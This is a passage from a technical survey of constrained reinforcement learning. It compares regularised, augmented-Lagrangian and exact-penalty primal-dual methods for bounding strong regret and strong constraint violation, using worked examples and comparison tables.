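Ent(π) is the entropy of the policy, the expected sum of −ln π_h(a|s) over the steps of an episode. It is zero for a deterministic policy and reaches its maximum, H ln A, when the policy plays all A actions with equal probability at every step. The learner maximises L_t and the opponent minimises it, so the entropy term favours randomised policies and the squared term discourages large multipliers.

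In the original two-action example, every policy is equally good at λ = 1. The extra terms give each multiplier exactly one best policy and each policy exactly one best multiplier. Ding and colleagues prove that the regularised problem has a unique saddle point.

The method takes one small step for each player per episode:

π_{k+1,h}(a|s) ∝ π_{k,h}(a|s) exp(η Q_{k,h}(s,a)),

λ_{k+1} = (1 − ηt) λ_k + η (C(π_k) − α), kept between 0 and a cap λ_max.

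The sign ∝ means that the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. Q_{k,h}(s,a) is the expected total of r − λ_k c − t ln π_k from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows π_k. With t = 0, these are the ordinary primal-dual updates. With t > 0, the multiplier also loses a fraction ηt of its value in every episode, and the policy drifts slightly towards playing all actions equally often.

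### The two-action example with damping

Let θ = ln(x/(1 − x)) be the log-odds of playing fast. If the learner knows the costs, and as long as the cap does not bind, the two updates become

θ_{k+1} = (1 − ηt) θ_k + η (1 − λ_k) and λ_{k+1} = (1 − ηt) λ_k + η (x_k − 0.5).

They come to rest when tθ = 1 − λ and tλ = x − 0.5. For t = 0.1 the solution is x ≈ 0.596 and λ ≈ 0.961, so the learner settles on playing fast about 60% of the time. That policy is stable but slightly unsafe, because its expected cost is 0.096 above the threshold.

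The excess arises because the multiplier loses a fraction ηt of its value each episode, and only a violation raises it again. Holding the multiplier at 0.961 therefore requires an excess of tλ = 0.1 × 0.961. With the entropy term alone, the example would settle at exactly x = 0.5 and λ = 1, and the oscillation would still die out, though half as fast. The squared term directly shrinks the multiplier's distance from the solution, which the convergence proofs for these primal-dual methods rely on.

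A smaller t reduces the excess but weakens the damping. At the table's step size of 0.001, one loop around the solution takes just under 13,000 episodes. The last two columns describe small swings near the solution.

| t | Probability of fast | Excess per episode | Swing lost per loop | Episodes until 1% of the swing is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.596 | 0.096 | 72% | 46,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 0.010 | 12% | 470,000 |
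| 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.001 | 1.1% | 5.3 million |

With t fixed at 0.1, strong violation grows by about 960 every 10,000 episodes once the learner has settled. This is less than the dual method's 2,550 in the earlier run, but the growth is still linear. Strong violation is sublinear only if t falls as the number of episodes rises, and a smaller t slows convergence. Most of the slow rates below come from this trade-off.

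### Why the distance to the solution shrinks

The proofs track a single number, called the potential, that combines the policy's distance from the regularised solution with the multiplier's. The distance between two sets of action probabilities p and q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)),

which is zero only if p and q are equal. Write π′ and λ′ for the regularised solution. The potential is

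Φ_k = Σ P(s at step h under π′) KL(π′_h(·|s), π_{k,h}(·|s)) + ½ (λ_k − λ′)²,

where the sum runs over all steps h and states s. States that the regularised solution never visits have no weight.

In the two-action example, the effect of t is easy to isolate. Let x′ and θ′ belong to the regularised solution. For very small steps, and per unit of step size, the policy part of the potential changes by

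−(x − x′)(λ − λ′) − t (x − x′)(θ − θ′),

and the multiplier part by

(x − x′)(λ − λ′) − t (λ − λ′)².

The first terms cancel. If t = 0, no other terms remain, so the potential stays constant. Up to an additive constant, it then equals the quantity that stayed fixed along the closed loop in the earlier section on signed violation. If t is positive, both remaining terms are negative or zero. The product (x − x′)(θ − θ′) equals the sum of the divergences between x and x′ in both directions, so it is at least as large as the divergence that appears in the potential. The potential therefore shrinks at a rate of at least t.

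In longer episodes, the defining inequality of a saddle point takes the place of this exact cancellation. Real steps also overshoot a little, which adds an error proportional to η². The result of Müller and colleagues for a known environment has the form

Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ηt)^k Φ_1 + ηB/t,

where B grows with the episode length, the number of actions and the square of the cap. The first term is the memory of the starting point and fades exponentially. The second stays, so the step size has to be small compared with t. With a step size of 0.01, the example needs t to be above roughly 0.00125. Below that, the overshoot outweighs the damping and the learner spirals away from the solution.

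A small potential Φ_k means that the policy is close to π′, not to the best safe policy π*. Müller and colleagues bound the reward shortfall relative to π* by H^(3/2) √(2Φ_k) + tH ln A, where the second term is the reward the learner may give up for entropy. Their bound on the violation has the same first term, plus a bias that depends on both t and the cap.

### Results for known environments

Ding and colleagues study tasks that run forever, with later rewards discounted. Earlier proofs that the policies themselves converge typically relied on one player updating much more slowly than the other, and Ding and colleagues note that such schemes are hard to tune. Their method uses the same step size for both players and needs on the order of 1/e⁶ policy updates to reach an error of e.

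Their proof covers a single constraint and keeps every action's probability above a small minimum so that −ln π cannot become too large. Müller and colleagues note that this restriction requires solving a small convex programme at every update. Lu and colleagues point to another condition, called coverage, which requires the task to have a positive chance of starting in each of its states. A task that always starts in the same state, as in this report's episodes, violates this condition.

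Optimistic gradients damp the oscillation without changing the solution. Each player steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which is an extrapolated guess at the next gradient. This optimism is unrelated to confidence widths. For the product uv from the earlier section, plain steps multiply the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η² in each round. Optimistic steps eventually multiply it by about 1 − η², so the iterates spiral inwards to the exact solution.

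Moskovitz and colleagues build ReLOAD on this idea and prove that its last iterate converges, though without a rate. According to Müller and colleagues, the proof covers an idealised version that updates occupancy measures, where each step takes at least as much computation as solving the linear programme outright. The practical version works with policies and has only experimental support. Ding and colleagues' second algorithm applies optimistic gradients directly to the policy, and its error falls exponentially. They assume in their proof that the optimal occupancy measure is unique, and Lu and colleagues warn that the constants in the rate may be unbounded.

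Müller and colleagues extend the regularised method to several constraints. They can also drop the minimum action probability, because their proof weights each −ln π by the action's probability, and the product stays bounded. Without it, the policy update has the simple form shown above.

Several constraints make it harder to bound the violation at the regularised solution. Müller and colleagues do so by making the cap large. Their bound on the bias is of order

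tλ_max + 1/λ_max,

so an error of e requires λ_max of order 1/e and t of order e². The overshoot then forces η down to e⁶. The potential needs about 1/(ηt) = 1/e⁸ updates to contract, and the published bound is 1/e¹⁰. The difference arises because the proof replaces the exponential decay by a bound that falls only as 1/k. The starting error is of order λ_max, or 1/e, and shrinking it to e at that rate costs another factor of 1/e².

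In October 2026, Lu and colleagues improved these rates, starting from the dual method. An entropy term makes the best response a smooth function of the multiplier. In the two-action example with t = 0.1, the best response is x = 1/(1 + exp(−10(1 − λ))), which passes through 0.5 at λ = 1 instead of jumping from one extreme to the other. Near the solution, a dual learner with a step size of 0.01 closes 2.5% of the multiplier's remaining distance per round. It does not circle the solution, because the policy responds to each new multiplier immediately.

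This dual descent needs on the order of 1/e⁴ policy updates, or 1/e² if the multiplier is also regularised. The count includes the updates in an inner loop that solves an entropy-regularised problem for every new multiplier. Replacing the loop with a single policy step gives a primal-dual method with a rate of 1/e⁵. If the learner first solves the problem for the starting multiplier accurately, the rate improves to 1/e^3.5. With n policy steps per multiplier step, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ⁿ, so two steps reduce it to 2.75. None of these results requires coverage.

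| Method | Constraints | Policy updates for error e | At e = 0.1 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | One | 1/e⁶ | 1,000,000 | Coverage, minimum action probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic gradients | One | ln(1/e) | Depends on the task | Coverage, unique optimal occupancy measure |
| ReLOAD | Several | No rate | – | Costly updates of occupancy measures |
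| Müller and colleagues | Several | 1/e¹⁰ | 10 billion | Fixed episode length |
| Lu and colleagues, primal-dual | Several | 1/e^3.5 | 3,200 | Accurate first policy, otherwise 1/e⁵ |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | Several | 1/e² | 100 | Inner loop |

The figures for e = 0.1 set all constants to 1 and ignore logarithms. They count updates made with exact values of each policy's reward and cost, so they leave out the data needed to learn the environment.

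### Where the exponent 13/14 comes from

For unknown environments, Müller and colleagues replace the exact values with optimistic estimates. The entropy estimate must be optimistic too. The learner knows the probabilities of its own actions, but the entropy it collects later depends on which states it reaches, so the entropy estimate also includes a bonus for uncertainty about the transitions.

Computing time matters for Müller and colleagues' claim to be first, because they acknowledge that an earlier primal-dual method by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024) has strong bounds of order √K. But in every episode, that method searches in tiny increments for a new multiplier. With five-step episodes and K = 10,000, the bound on this search is at least of order K⁸, or 10³² computing steps per episode.

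Müller and colleagues choose their parameters according to K. Leaving out constants that depend on the task,

t = K^(−1/7), η = K^(−5/7) and λ_max = K^(1/14).

Four kinds of error then enter the bound on the strong violation.

| Source of error | Size in one episode | Total over K episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | λ_max exp(−ηtk/2) | λ_max/(ηt) = K^(13/14) |
| Overshoot | λ_max √(η/t) = K^(−3/14) | K^(11/14) |
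| Estimation | at most √(ηλ_max √K) = K^(−1/14) | K^(13/14) |
| Regularisation bias | tλ_max + 1/λ_max = K^(−1/14) | K^(13/14) |

The estimation term contains √K because the errors in the estimated values add up to about √K over the run. The update multiplies these errors by η and by the multiplier, and taking the square root converts the potential back into a violation.

Three of the four totals are equal, which fixes the exponent. Suppose the cap is K^c. The two parts of the bias balance when t = K^(−2c), which makes the bias K^(−c) per episode. Keeping the estimation error no larger than the bias requires η = K^(−1/2−3c). The starting point then contributes K^(1/2+6c) in total, and the bias contributes K^(1−c). These are equal when c = 1/14, so the strong violation is of order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. The strong regret has the same exponent.

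### Better rates for unknown environments

The uniform-PAC algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues, which has strong bounds of order K^(6/7), is also an optimistic, regularised primal-dual method. A fixed t could not give a uniform-PAC guarantee, because at t = 0.1, for example, the two-action learner would exceed the threshold by more than 0.09 forever. The regularisation therefore has to fade during the run instead of depending on a K chosen in advance.

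In September 2026, Tran and colleagues found that the growing cap in the analysis of Müller and colleagues is unnecessary. Let g be the Slater gap. At the price λ′, the regularised solution does at least as well as the policy with that gap, whose regularised Lagrangian is at least gλ′. But λ′ is also the opponent's best choice, so it leaves the learner with no more than a multiplier of zero would, which is at most H + tH ln A. Therefore

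λ′ ≤ H (1 + t ln A)/g.

A fixed cap of 2H(1 + ln A)/g lies above this value, so it does not bind at the solution. The multiplier then settles where its leak balances the excess, as in the two-action example, and the violation at the regularised solution is exactly tλ′. To keep the violation near e, the learner needs only t of order e instead of e².

In the analysis of Müller and colleagues, the slowest-shrinking error term falls as K^(−1/14) over K episodes, so the final policy needs about 1/e¹⁴ episodes to reach an error of e. Tran and colleagues reduce this to 1/e⁶. Much of the improvement depends on the cap, since by their own account the same analysis would give 1/e¹² with a growing cap. No algorithm can do better than 1/e² in general.

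The rate of 1/e⁶ applies if the learner runs one episode per update and keeps all its data. If the learner instead collects a fresh batch for every policy and discards each batch after use, the rate is 1/e¹⁰, because it needs about 1/e⁴ updates with about 1/e⁶ episodes each.

The guarantee of Tran and colleagues covers only the last policy. Their step size is about 1/(tK), so the influence of the starting point takes the whole run to fade, up to a logarithmic factor, and many earlier episodes may be clearly unsafe. Müller and colleagues use a larger step size relative to the length of the run, which lets them bound the total strong violation. Combining their sum with the fixed cap would improve this bound too. Balancing the terms for bias, estimation and the starting point would then give t = K^(−1/8) and a strong violation of order K^(7/8), which is still slightly worse than the bound of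 Kitamura and colleagues.

Tran and colleagues also extend the method to tasks with too many states to list. In the simplest case, known numerical features describe each state and action, and rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The learner estimates values by regression, without building a model of the transitions. Its policy has a fixed number of parameters and makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. The exact update would instead multiply the policy by a new factor each time, so a learner without a table would have to store every past estimate.

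The bounds then depend on the number of features instead of the number of states, but the formula must be able to represent each policy update closely. The final error contains the cube root of the representation error, so an accuracy of 0.1 requires a representation error of about 0.001, or less if episodes are long. A second result replaces the linear assumption with more general classes of functions. Extending the results to neural networks and continuous actions remains an open problem.

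### What the bounds mean for realistic runs

For e = 0.1, 1/e¹⁴ is 10¹⁴ episodes, which would take about 3,200 years on a simulator that runs 1,000 episodes per second. 1/e⁶ is a million episodes, which would take 17 minutes. The strong totals improve too. After a million episodes, K^(6/7) is about 139,000, a little more than a third of K^(13/14), and it rules out alternation between fast and slow after about 16,400 episodes instead of 268 million.

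These comparisons set the constants to 1, but the real constants are large. In the random test problem of Müller and colleagues, S, A and H are all 5. If its Slater gap is 1, one factor in their bound, H^(9/2)/g², is about 1,400. No learner can exceed the threshold by more than 5 in an episode, so the bound is weaker than this trivial limit until about 10³⁴ episodes. The bound of Tran and colleagues contains the factor (SA)³H¹⁶ and comes to about 2 × 10²¹ episodes for the same problem at e = 0.1. Neither theorem certifies safety in any feasible run, even on this tiny problem. The theorems do establish that regularisation removes the indefinite oscillation and how the error scales.

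In simulations by Müller and colleagues, the oscillation fades within 4,000 episodes, but with parameters far from those in their theorem. For K = 4,000 and a gap of 1, the theorem prescribes t ≈ 0.31 and a step size of about 0.0001. With these values, the bound on the starting potential would shrink by only 12% over the run. In the experiments, they used t = 0.01 or 0.02 and step sizes from 0.05 to 0.2. Their exploration bonus was also about 450 times smaller than the proof's bonus would be at a failure probability of 5%. They acknowledge that the theorem's settings would need many episodes to show a benefit, because t falls so slowly.

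The tuned results still support the mechanism. Müller and colleagues saw the size of the swings change with t, as in the two-action example. Tran and colleagues ran their method for 15,000 updates on a small synthetic task with linear features, with and without regularisation at the same threshold. The regularised runs flattened out sooner, and a measure of fluctuation within each of 30 runs confirmed the difference.

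The tuning is harder to transfer to a real environment. Müller and colleagues picked the best of six combinations of step size and t in hindsight, but a learner whose violations do real harm cannot make six trial runs first. It also cannot choose a very small t to be safe, because the oscillations then last longer. A tightened threshold can compensate for the remaining bias, but the learner still has to choose t and the step size before it knows the task.

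## Primal-dual methods that charge only for violations

Regularised methods stop the oscillation by shifting the solution slightly, and their guaranteed rates are slow. Another group of methods keeps the original solution and changes the penalty instead. An ordinary multiplier penalises each unit of cost above the threshold, but it also gives a bonus for each unit below it. These methods keep only the penalty. As with clipping in general, backward induction cannot handle such a penalty directly.

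### A price that rises with the excess

OptAug-CMDP, the algorithm in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, uses an augmented Lagrangian. With R̃_k and C̃_k for the optimistic estimates of reward and cost, it chooses the policy that maximises

R̃_k(π) − [λ_k + η_k (C̃_k(π) − α)]+² / (2η_k),

and then updates the multiplier in the usual way:

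λ_{k+1} = [λ_k + η_k (C̃_k(π_k) − α)]+.

The marginal penalty on cost is now λ_k + η_k (C̃_k(π) − α), or zero if that is negative. It rises with the policy's cost. In the two-action example with a multiplier of 1, the marginal penalty is below 1 for x < 0.5 and above 1 for x > 0.5. The objective therefore has a single peak at x = 0.5, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian is flat.

Suppose the learner knows the costs and uses a step size of 0.01. It plays fast for 200 episodes, as the dual method did, but plays x = 0.5 from then on. Its strong violation is 100, compared with 2,550 for the dual method over 10,000 episodes. A step size of 10 reduces the violation further in this example. The learner plays x = 0.6 in the first episode, which raises the multiplier to exactly 1, and the total strong violation is 0.1.

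Choosing each policy is now a harder planning problem because the squared term is not linear in the occupancy measure. The problem is still convex, and the paper solves it with the Frank–Wolfe method, which solves a series of linear problems. At each step, the method computes the penalty weight at the current occupancy measure and uses backward induction to solve the ordinary Markov decision process with that weight. It then moves the occupancy measure part of the way towards that solution. In the two-action example, each solution is either always fast or always slow. The learner still swings between these extremes while planning, but it plays only the resulting mixture.

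The inner loop can be very long. To reach an accuracy of ε_k, the number of planning problems it has to solve in an episode is of order

η_k m S²AH / ε_k.

The proof uses step sizes that grow as k^2.5 and error tolerances that shrink at the same rate, where k counts the episodes after an initial training phase. The upper bound on the number of planning problems per episode therefore grows as k^5. If S, A and H are all 5 and the constants are 1, the bound for the hundredth episode is about 6 trillion problems, which would take more than two months to solve at a million per second. The loop may finish much sooner in practice.

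The step sizes have to grow because the estimates change in every episode, which changes the optimal multiplier. The proof only guarantees that λ_k grows no faster than k. The reward lost through imperfect optimisation in episode k is then of order λ_k²/η_k, or k²/k^2.5 = 1/√k, and these losses add up to order √K.

Under these settings, the strong violation is of order √(𝒩SAH⁴K), plus a term that does not grow with K. The strong regret has the same bound plus the regret from an initial phase, in which the learner repeats a policy known to satisfy the constraint with slack. The learner must be given this policy and either its slack or a lower bound on it. The phase is necessary because the planner later picks whichever transition model suits its new policy, and that model could overstate the safe policy's cost. In the same small problem, with a slack of 1 and up to five possible next states,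 the phase lasts about 300,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

That is a strong assumption for a √K bound, because a learner that knows such a policy can avoid violations altogether, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues showed in 2021. OptAug-CMDP's contribution is to show that a Lagrangian method can have strong bounds at all, a question Efroni and colleagues had left open.

### A price with only two values

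Stradi and colleagues remove both the inner loop and the known safe policy. Their algorithm is called CPD-PO, for constrained primal-dual policy optimisation. Let g be the Slater gap, which the algorithm takes as an input. With one constraint, each episode has three steps:

1. The learner plays π_k and updates its estimates.
2. It computes an optimistic estimate of the expected cost of π_k. If the estimate is at or below the threshold, it sets λ_k = 0. Otherwise it sets λ_k = (H + 1)/g.
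3. It changes its policy slightly to suit the reward r − λ_k c, again with optimistic estimates of r and c.

If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier, which takes one of the same two values. The estimate in step 2 uses the average transitions observed so far, so computing it takes one backward pass through the episode.

The multiplier does not depend on past violations. Multiplied by the excess cost, it gives

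λ_k (C(π_k) − α) = ((H + 1)/g) [C(π_k) − α]+,

apart from estimation error. The learner thus pays a constant times the positive part. Yet within any one episode λ_k is just a number, so r − λ_k c is an ordinary reward for each step, and the learner can improve its policy state by state.

In the two-action example, H is 1 and g is 0.5, so the charge is 4 per unit of excess. The payoff after the charge is

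x − 4 [x − 0.5]+.

The penalised payoff rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, the best safe policy, then falls to −1 at x = 1. Optimisation researchers call such a penalty exact, because maximising the penalised payoff solves the constrained problem itself rather than an approximation of it. A quadratic penalty is not exact. With a penalty of 4[x − 0.5]+², the peak would be at x = 0.625, because this penalty is almost zero for small excesses.

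The method has to switch the price off, because a fixed price of 4 would give a payoff of 2 − 3x and the learner would always play slow. It also has to take small policy steps. If the learner played its best response to each price, it would play fast after a safe episode and slow after an unsafe one, which is the alternation the method is supposed to prevent.

A simplified version with known costs shows how the two ingredients work together. The learner starts from x = 0.5 and changes the log-odds of playing fast by η(1 − λ_k) in each episode. The log-odds rise by η after a safe episode and fall by 3η after an unsafe one. With η = 0.01, the probability of playing fast cycles through 0.5, 0.5025, 0.495 and 0.4975.

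| Method, costs known | Episodes | Step size | Strong violation | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 10,000 | 0.01 | 2,550 | 2,450 |
| Two-value price | 10,000 | 0.01 | 6 | 19 |
| Dual | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 250,500 | 249,500 |
| Two-value price | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 63 | 188 |

With the two-value price, both totals grow tenfold when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold, in line with √K. The learner keeps oscillating, but the oscillations shrink in proportion to the step size, unlike those of the ordinary primal-dual method.

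### Why violating the constraint never pays

The high price is just above the most that a violation could be worth. Write

P(π) = R(π) − ((H + 1)/g) [C(π) − α]+

for a policy's payoff after the charge. A safe policy pays nothing, so its payoff is at most R(π*). The extra reward that an unsafe policy earns over π* is at most λ* times its excess cost, where λ* is the optimal multiplier, and λ* is at most H/g. The charge is (H + 1)/g per unit, which exceeds the possible gain by at least 1/g. Every policy therefore satisfies

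R(π*) − P(π) ≥ (1/g) [C(π) − α]+.

Let D be the sum of R(π*) − P(π_k) over all K episodes. This is a signed regret on the penalised payoff, but none of its terms is negative, so there is nothing to cancel. The reward of a policy is never lower than its payoff after the charge. Hence

strong regret ≤ D and strong violation ≤ g × D.

It remains to bound D. With multiplier λ_k, the Lagrangian of π_k equals P(π_k). The Lagrangian of π* is at least R(π*), because π* is safe and λ_k is never negative. So D is at most the amount by which π* would have outperformed the learner on a sequence of ordinary tasks with rewards r − λ_k c.

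These rewards jump whenever the Lagrange multiplier switches, and the learner's own policies determine when it switches. Stradi and colleagues therefore need a policy learner whose regret bound holds for any sequence of rewards, even one that an opponent chose. They use PO-DB, which Luo and colleagues published in 2021. It updates action probabilities much as the primal-dual methods do, but adds a bonus for exploration. Its regret grows as √K, with an extra factor of order Hm/g here because the multiplier's high value widens the range of the rewards.

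In an unknown environment, the learner may set the penalty to zero for a policy that is slightly unsafe. If its optimistic estimate of the cost of fast is 0.9 instead of 1, it can play fast with probability up to 0.556 without a penalty and earn up to 0.056 more than the best safe policy. Stradi and colleagues bound such gains by the confidence widths for the costs and the errors in the predicted state visits, multiplied by a factor of order Hm/g. They add this bound to each term of D to keep the term non-negative. The added bounds sum to only about √K over the whole run, so the argument still works.

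Their notation counts the states of each step separately. Converted to S states that recur at every step, and without logarithms, the results are

strong regret of order (m/g) (H⁴S√(AK) + H⁵) and strong violation of order m (H⁴S√(AK) + H⁵).

The violation bound does not depend on the gap g because multiplying D by g cancels the 1/g in D. A very small gap therefore weakens the reward guarantee but not the safety guarantee.

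With S, A and H equal to 5, one constraint and constants of 1, CPD-PO's violation bound falls below the trivial limit of 5 per episode after about 2 million episodes. The regularised method of Müller and colleagues needed about 10³⁴ episodes to reach the same point. The linear-programming learner OptCMDP needs only about 5,000, so CPD-PO is still much less statistically efficient, though it requires less computation.

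### What CPD-PO has to know

The weak point is the need to know the Slater gap g, the largest margin by which a policy can satisfy the constraints. A learner in an unknown environment would not normally know it. A lower bound on g is enough, since using a smaller value only raises the penalty for violations. The violation bound stays the same, and the regret bound grows in proportion to 1/g.

Overestimating the gap can make the charge too small to prevent violations. Suppose slow has a cost of 0.45, fast has a cost of 0.55, and the threshold is still 0.5. The rewards are 0 and 1, so the best safe policy again plays fast half the time and earns 0.5. The gap is 0.05 and the correct charge is 40 per unit. If someone enters a gap of 0.5, the charge is only 4. Always playing fast then has a payoff of 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8, which is better than any safe policy can earn. The learner moves towards always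 playing fast and stays there, and its strong violation grows by almost 0.05 in every episode. The multiplier does not respond to accumulated violations, so it cannot correct the mistake. An ordinary multiplier would keep rising until violations no longer increased the payoff, unless its cap was too low.

CPD-PO also has no last-iterate guarantee, because its two theorems bound only totals over K episodes, not the performance of the final policy π_K. In the simplified run, the final policy is close to the best safe one because the learner's steps are small and there is only one state. In a larger problem, the learner may still be exploring at the end. Regularised methods do have guarantees for the final policy, which is a reason to accept their slower rates if that policy will be deployed without further tests.

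In some tasks, even the safest policy only just meets the threshold, so there is no gap. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret and signed violation of order √K are possible in this case. It also gives guarantees for strong violation.

### Searching for the right price in every episode

In *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024), the learner searches within each episode for a multiplier that balances reward against violation, instead of carrying one over from the previous episode. It uses softmax policies, which play each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. As with the entropy term in regularised methods, the policy then changes smoothly with the multiplier instead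 of jumping between extremes, so a search can find the best safe policy.

The method uses linear features, so it can handle tasks with too many states to list. With d features, its regret and strong violation are both of order √(d³H⁴K), and it does not need a Slater gap. The obstacle is the running time of its search, which came to 10³² steps per episode in the earlier example. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Linear CMDPs* (2025) defines the usual standard for efficiency as computing time polynomial in the problem's parameters, excluding the number of states. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) describes the method of Ghosh and colleagues as computationally inefficient.

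APMPO, a newer algorithm from *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation*, also uses compact features and is computationally efficient. According to Yu and colleagues' comparison, it achieves √K with a Slater gap and K^(3/4) without one.

### Costs that change from episode to episode

All these methods assume that expected costs stay the same. If an opponent can choose new costs for every episode, the learner cannot average out its errors, and a penalty based on a known gap may be useless because the opponent can make the gap arbitrarily small. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with an algorithm called OMDPD. The comparison policy must satisfy the constraint in every episode, and the learner sees the full cost table after each episode.

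OMDPD applies the clipping device directly to occupancy measures. Its multiplier is an exponential function of the strong violation so far, as in the method of Sinha and Vaze. The penalty starts small and grows as violations accumulate, so the learner does not have to know the right multiplier in advance. Zhu and colleagues prove bounds of order √K on signed regret and strong violation for both fixed and changing costs, without assuming a Slater gap or a known safe policy. If the costs are fixed and a Slater gap exists, the earlier inequality between signed and strong regret extends the result to strong regret.

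OMDPD saves little computation compared with linear programming. In every episode it solves two convex problems over all occupancy measures that fit the confidence limits, each with at least as many variables as the linear programme.

The paper's experiment is weak evidence that the method works when costs change. Zhu and colleagues simulate five states, three actions and five-step episodes with a threshold of 0, and report that strong violation grows sublinearly over 3,000 episodes. For the changing costs, they draw values independently in each episode from a set symmetric around zero, from −1 to 1. If positive and negative values are equally likely, any policy chosen before the draw exceeds the threshold about as often as it stays below it, so strong violation would have to grow linearly under any algorithm. The costs behind the reported curve were presumably milder than this description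 suggests.

Yu, Wei and Lee handle changing costs without occupancy measures. Their paper covers tasks with linear features in which an opponent chooses both rewards and costs. The learner sees both in full after each episode and has to learn only the transitions. Like CPD-PO, their algorithm turns the price on and off. Write Ĉ_k for the estimated cost of π_k and Y_k for the current price. The learner uses Y_k in its policy update if Ĉ_k is at or above the threshold, and zero otherwise. If Ȳ_k is the price it actually uses, then

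Y_k [Ĉ_k − α]+ = Ȳ_k (Ĉ_k − α).

The right-hand side is linear in the cost, so the standard analysis for ordinary tasks applies again. Unlike in CPD-PO, the price when switched on is not a constant. It is an exponential function of a running total Z_k, which collects only positive estimated violations:

Z_{k+1} = Z_k + [Ĉ_k − α]+ − R_k and Y_k = γ exp(γZ_k),

where γ is a small constant of order 1/√K. The correction R_k comes from the method for random constraints that Yu and colleagues published in June 2026. Its main part is proportional to

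Y_k / √(Y_1² + … + Y_k²).

As in that method, the correction cancels the term in the regret bound that grows with the Lagrange multipliers, and it totals only about √K over the run.

Linear features cause a further problem. The learner fits its value estimates to data that also shaped its policies, so its confidence limits must hold for every value function it could produce, and they widen as these functions become more varied. An earlier method for the same kind of task, with bounds of order K^(3/4), kept the multiplier stable by mixing a little random play into every policy, but this made the policies more complicated. The new correction makes the mixing unnecessary. Since an exponential multiplier could in principle become enormous, Yu and colleagues cap it at K⁸ and prove that with high probability the cap never takes effect.

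The regret and the strong violation are then both of order

√(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K) + d³H⁴,

without any Slater gap. The computing time for the basic version, which bounds signed violation, is of order d³HK + d²AHK² for the whole run. With ten features, five actions, five-step episodes and K = 10,000, that is about 250 billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

With the constants in the proof, the exponential multiplier takes a long time to become effective. In the two-action example, with an idle second step added because the theorem requires at least two steps, the basic version uses a γ of at most 1/(72√K). The running total can grow by at most 0.5 per episode, so the multiplier stays below 0.015 in a run of a million episodes. Violations stop being advantageous only when the multiplier reaches 1, which cannot happen before about episode 19 million in a run of 100 million.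 A practical version would need a much larger γ. CPD-PO avoids this delay because it uses the known gap to set the right multiplier from the start.

| Method | Costs | Regret and strong violation | Main requirements | Main computing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAug-CMDP | Fixed | √K | A known safe policy and its slack | About k⁵ planning problems in episode k |
| CPD-PO | Fixed | √K | The Slater gap or a lower bound on it | One policy update per episode |
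| Ghosh and colleagues | Fixed | √K | Linear features | A very long search in every episode |
| APMPO | Fixed | √K with a gap, K^(3/4) without | Linear features | Efficient |
| OMDPD | Fixed or changing | √K | For changing costs, a policy that is safe in every episode and full feedback on costs | Two convex problems per episode |
| Yu and colleagues | Changing | √K | Linear features, a policy that is safe in every episode, full feedback on rewards and costs | Closed-form policy updates |

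Yu and colleagues say that small modifications would adapt their algorithm to random costs with a fixed distribution, where the learner sees only the costs of the actions it takes. An ordinary table of states and actions is a special case of linear features, with d = SA. If the modified algorithm keeps its guarantee for strong violation, it would not need the Slater gap that CPD-PO needs. However, the algorithm starts a new phase whenever it has collected enough new data, and each phase begins with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. If a phase begins shortly before the run ends, the final policy may be little better than random.

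## Safety margins and violation that stops growing

For learners without a known safe policy, the best bounds on strong violation so far grow as √K. A learner can try to stop this growth by planning in episode k for the tighter constraint C(π) ≤ α − ε_k, where the safety margin ε_k is meant to offset the learner's errors. This works for signed violation even with an ordinary primal-dual method, but it works for strong violation only if the errors shrink.

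### Summed margins offset summed errors

Liu and colleagues, whose zero-violation algorithm appeared in the first section, also give a method for learners that know no safe policy. OptPess-PrimalDual plays the best policy at the current price by backward induction, with optimistic estimates C̃_k of the costs, and then sets

λ_{k+1} = [λ_k + C̃_k(π_k) + ε_k − α]+.

The price per unit of cost is λ_k divided by a factor that grows as √k, which does the work of a shrinking step size. Adding up the updates as for the dual method gives

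signed violation ≤ estimation error + λ_{K+1} − Σ ε_k.

The estimation error and the final multiplier both grow as √K, so the margins have to add up to something slightly larger. Liu and colleagues use

ε_k = 5H² √(S³A) (L_k + 1) / √(k L_k), with L_k = ln(k/δ′),

where δ′ is the allowed failure probability divided by 16S²AH. This odd expression is the derivative of 10H² √(S³A k L_k), so the margins sum to about that amount. The estimation error is at most 8H² √(S³A K L_K), and the multiplier adds about 8H² √K, both apart from terms that hardly grow. Except in tiny problems, 10 is enough to cover both, and the signed violation stays below a constant however long the learner runs.

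Tightening the constraint loses little reward. If some policy satisfies the original constraint with slack g, then playing it with probability ε_k/g, and π* otherwise, satisfies the tightened constraint and loses at most Hε_k/g in reward. These losses also add up to order √K, so the regret grows at the same rate, with an extra factor of 1/g. The learner has to know the expected cost of some strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself.

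The constant is large, though, so the margin is initially too wide for any policy to satisfy the tightened constraint. With S, A and H equal to 5, a slack of 1 and a failure probability of 5%, the margin takes about 1.4 billion episodes to fall to half the slack. Until then, the bound allows the largest possible violation in every episode.

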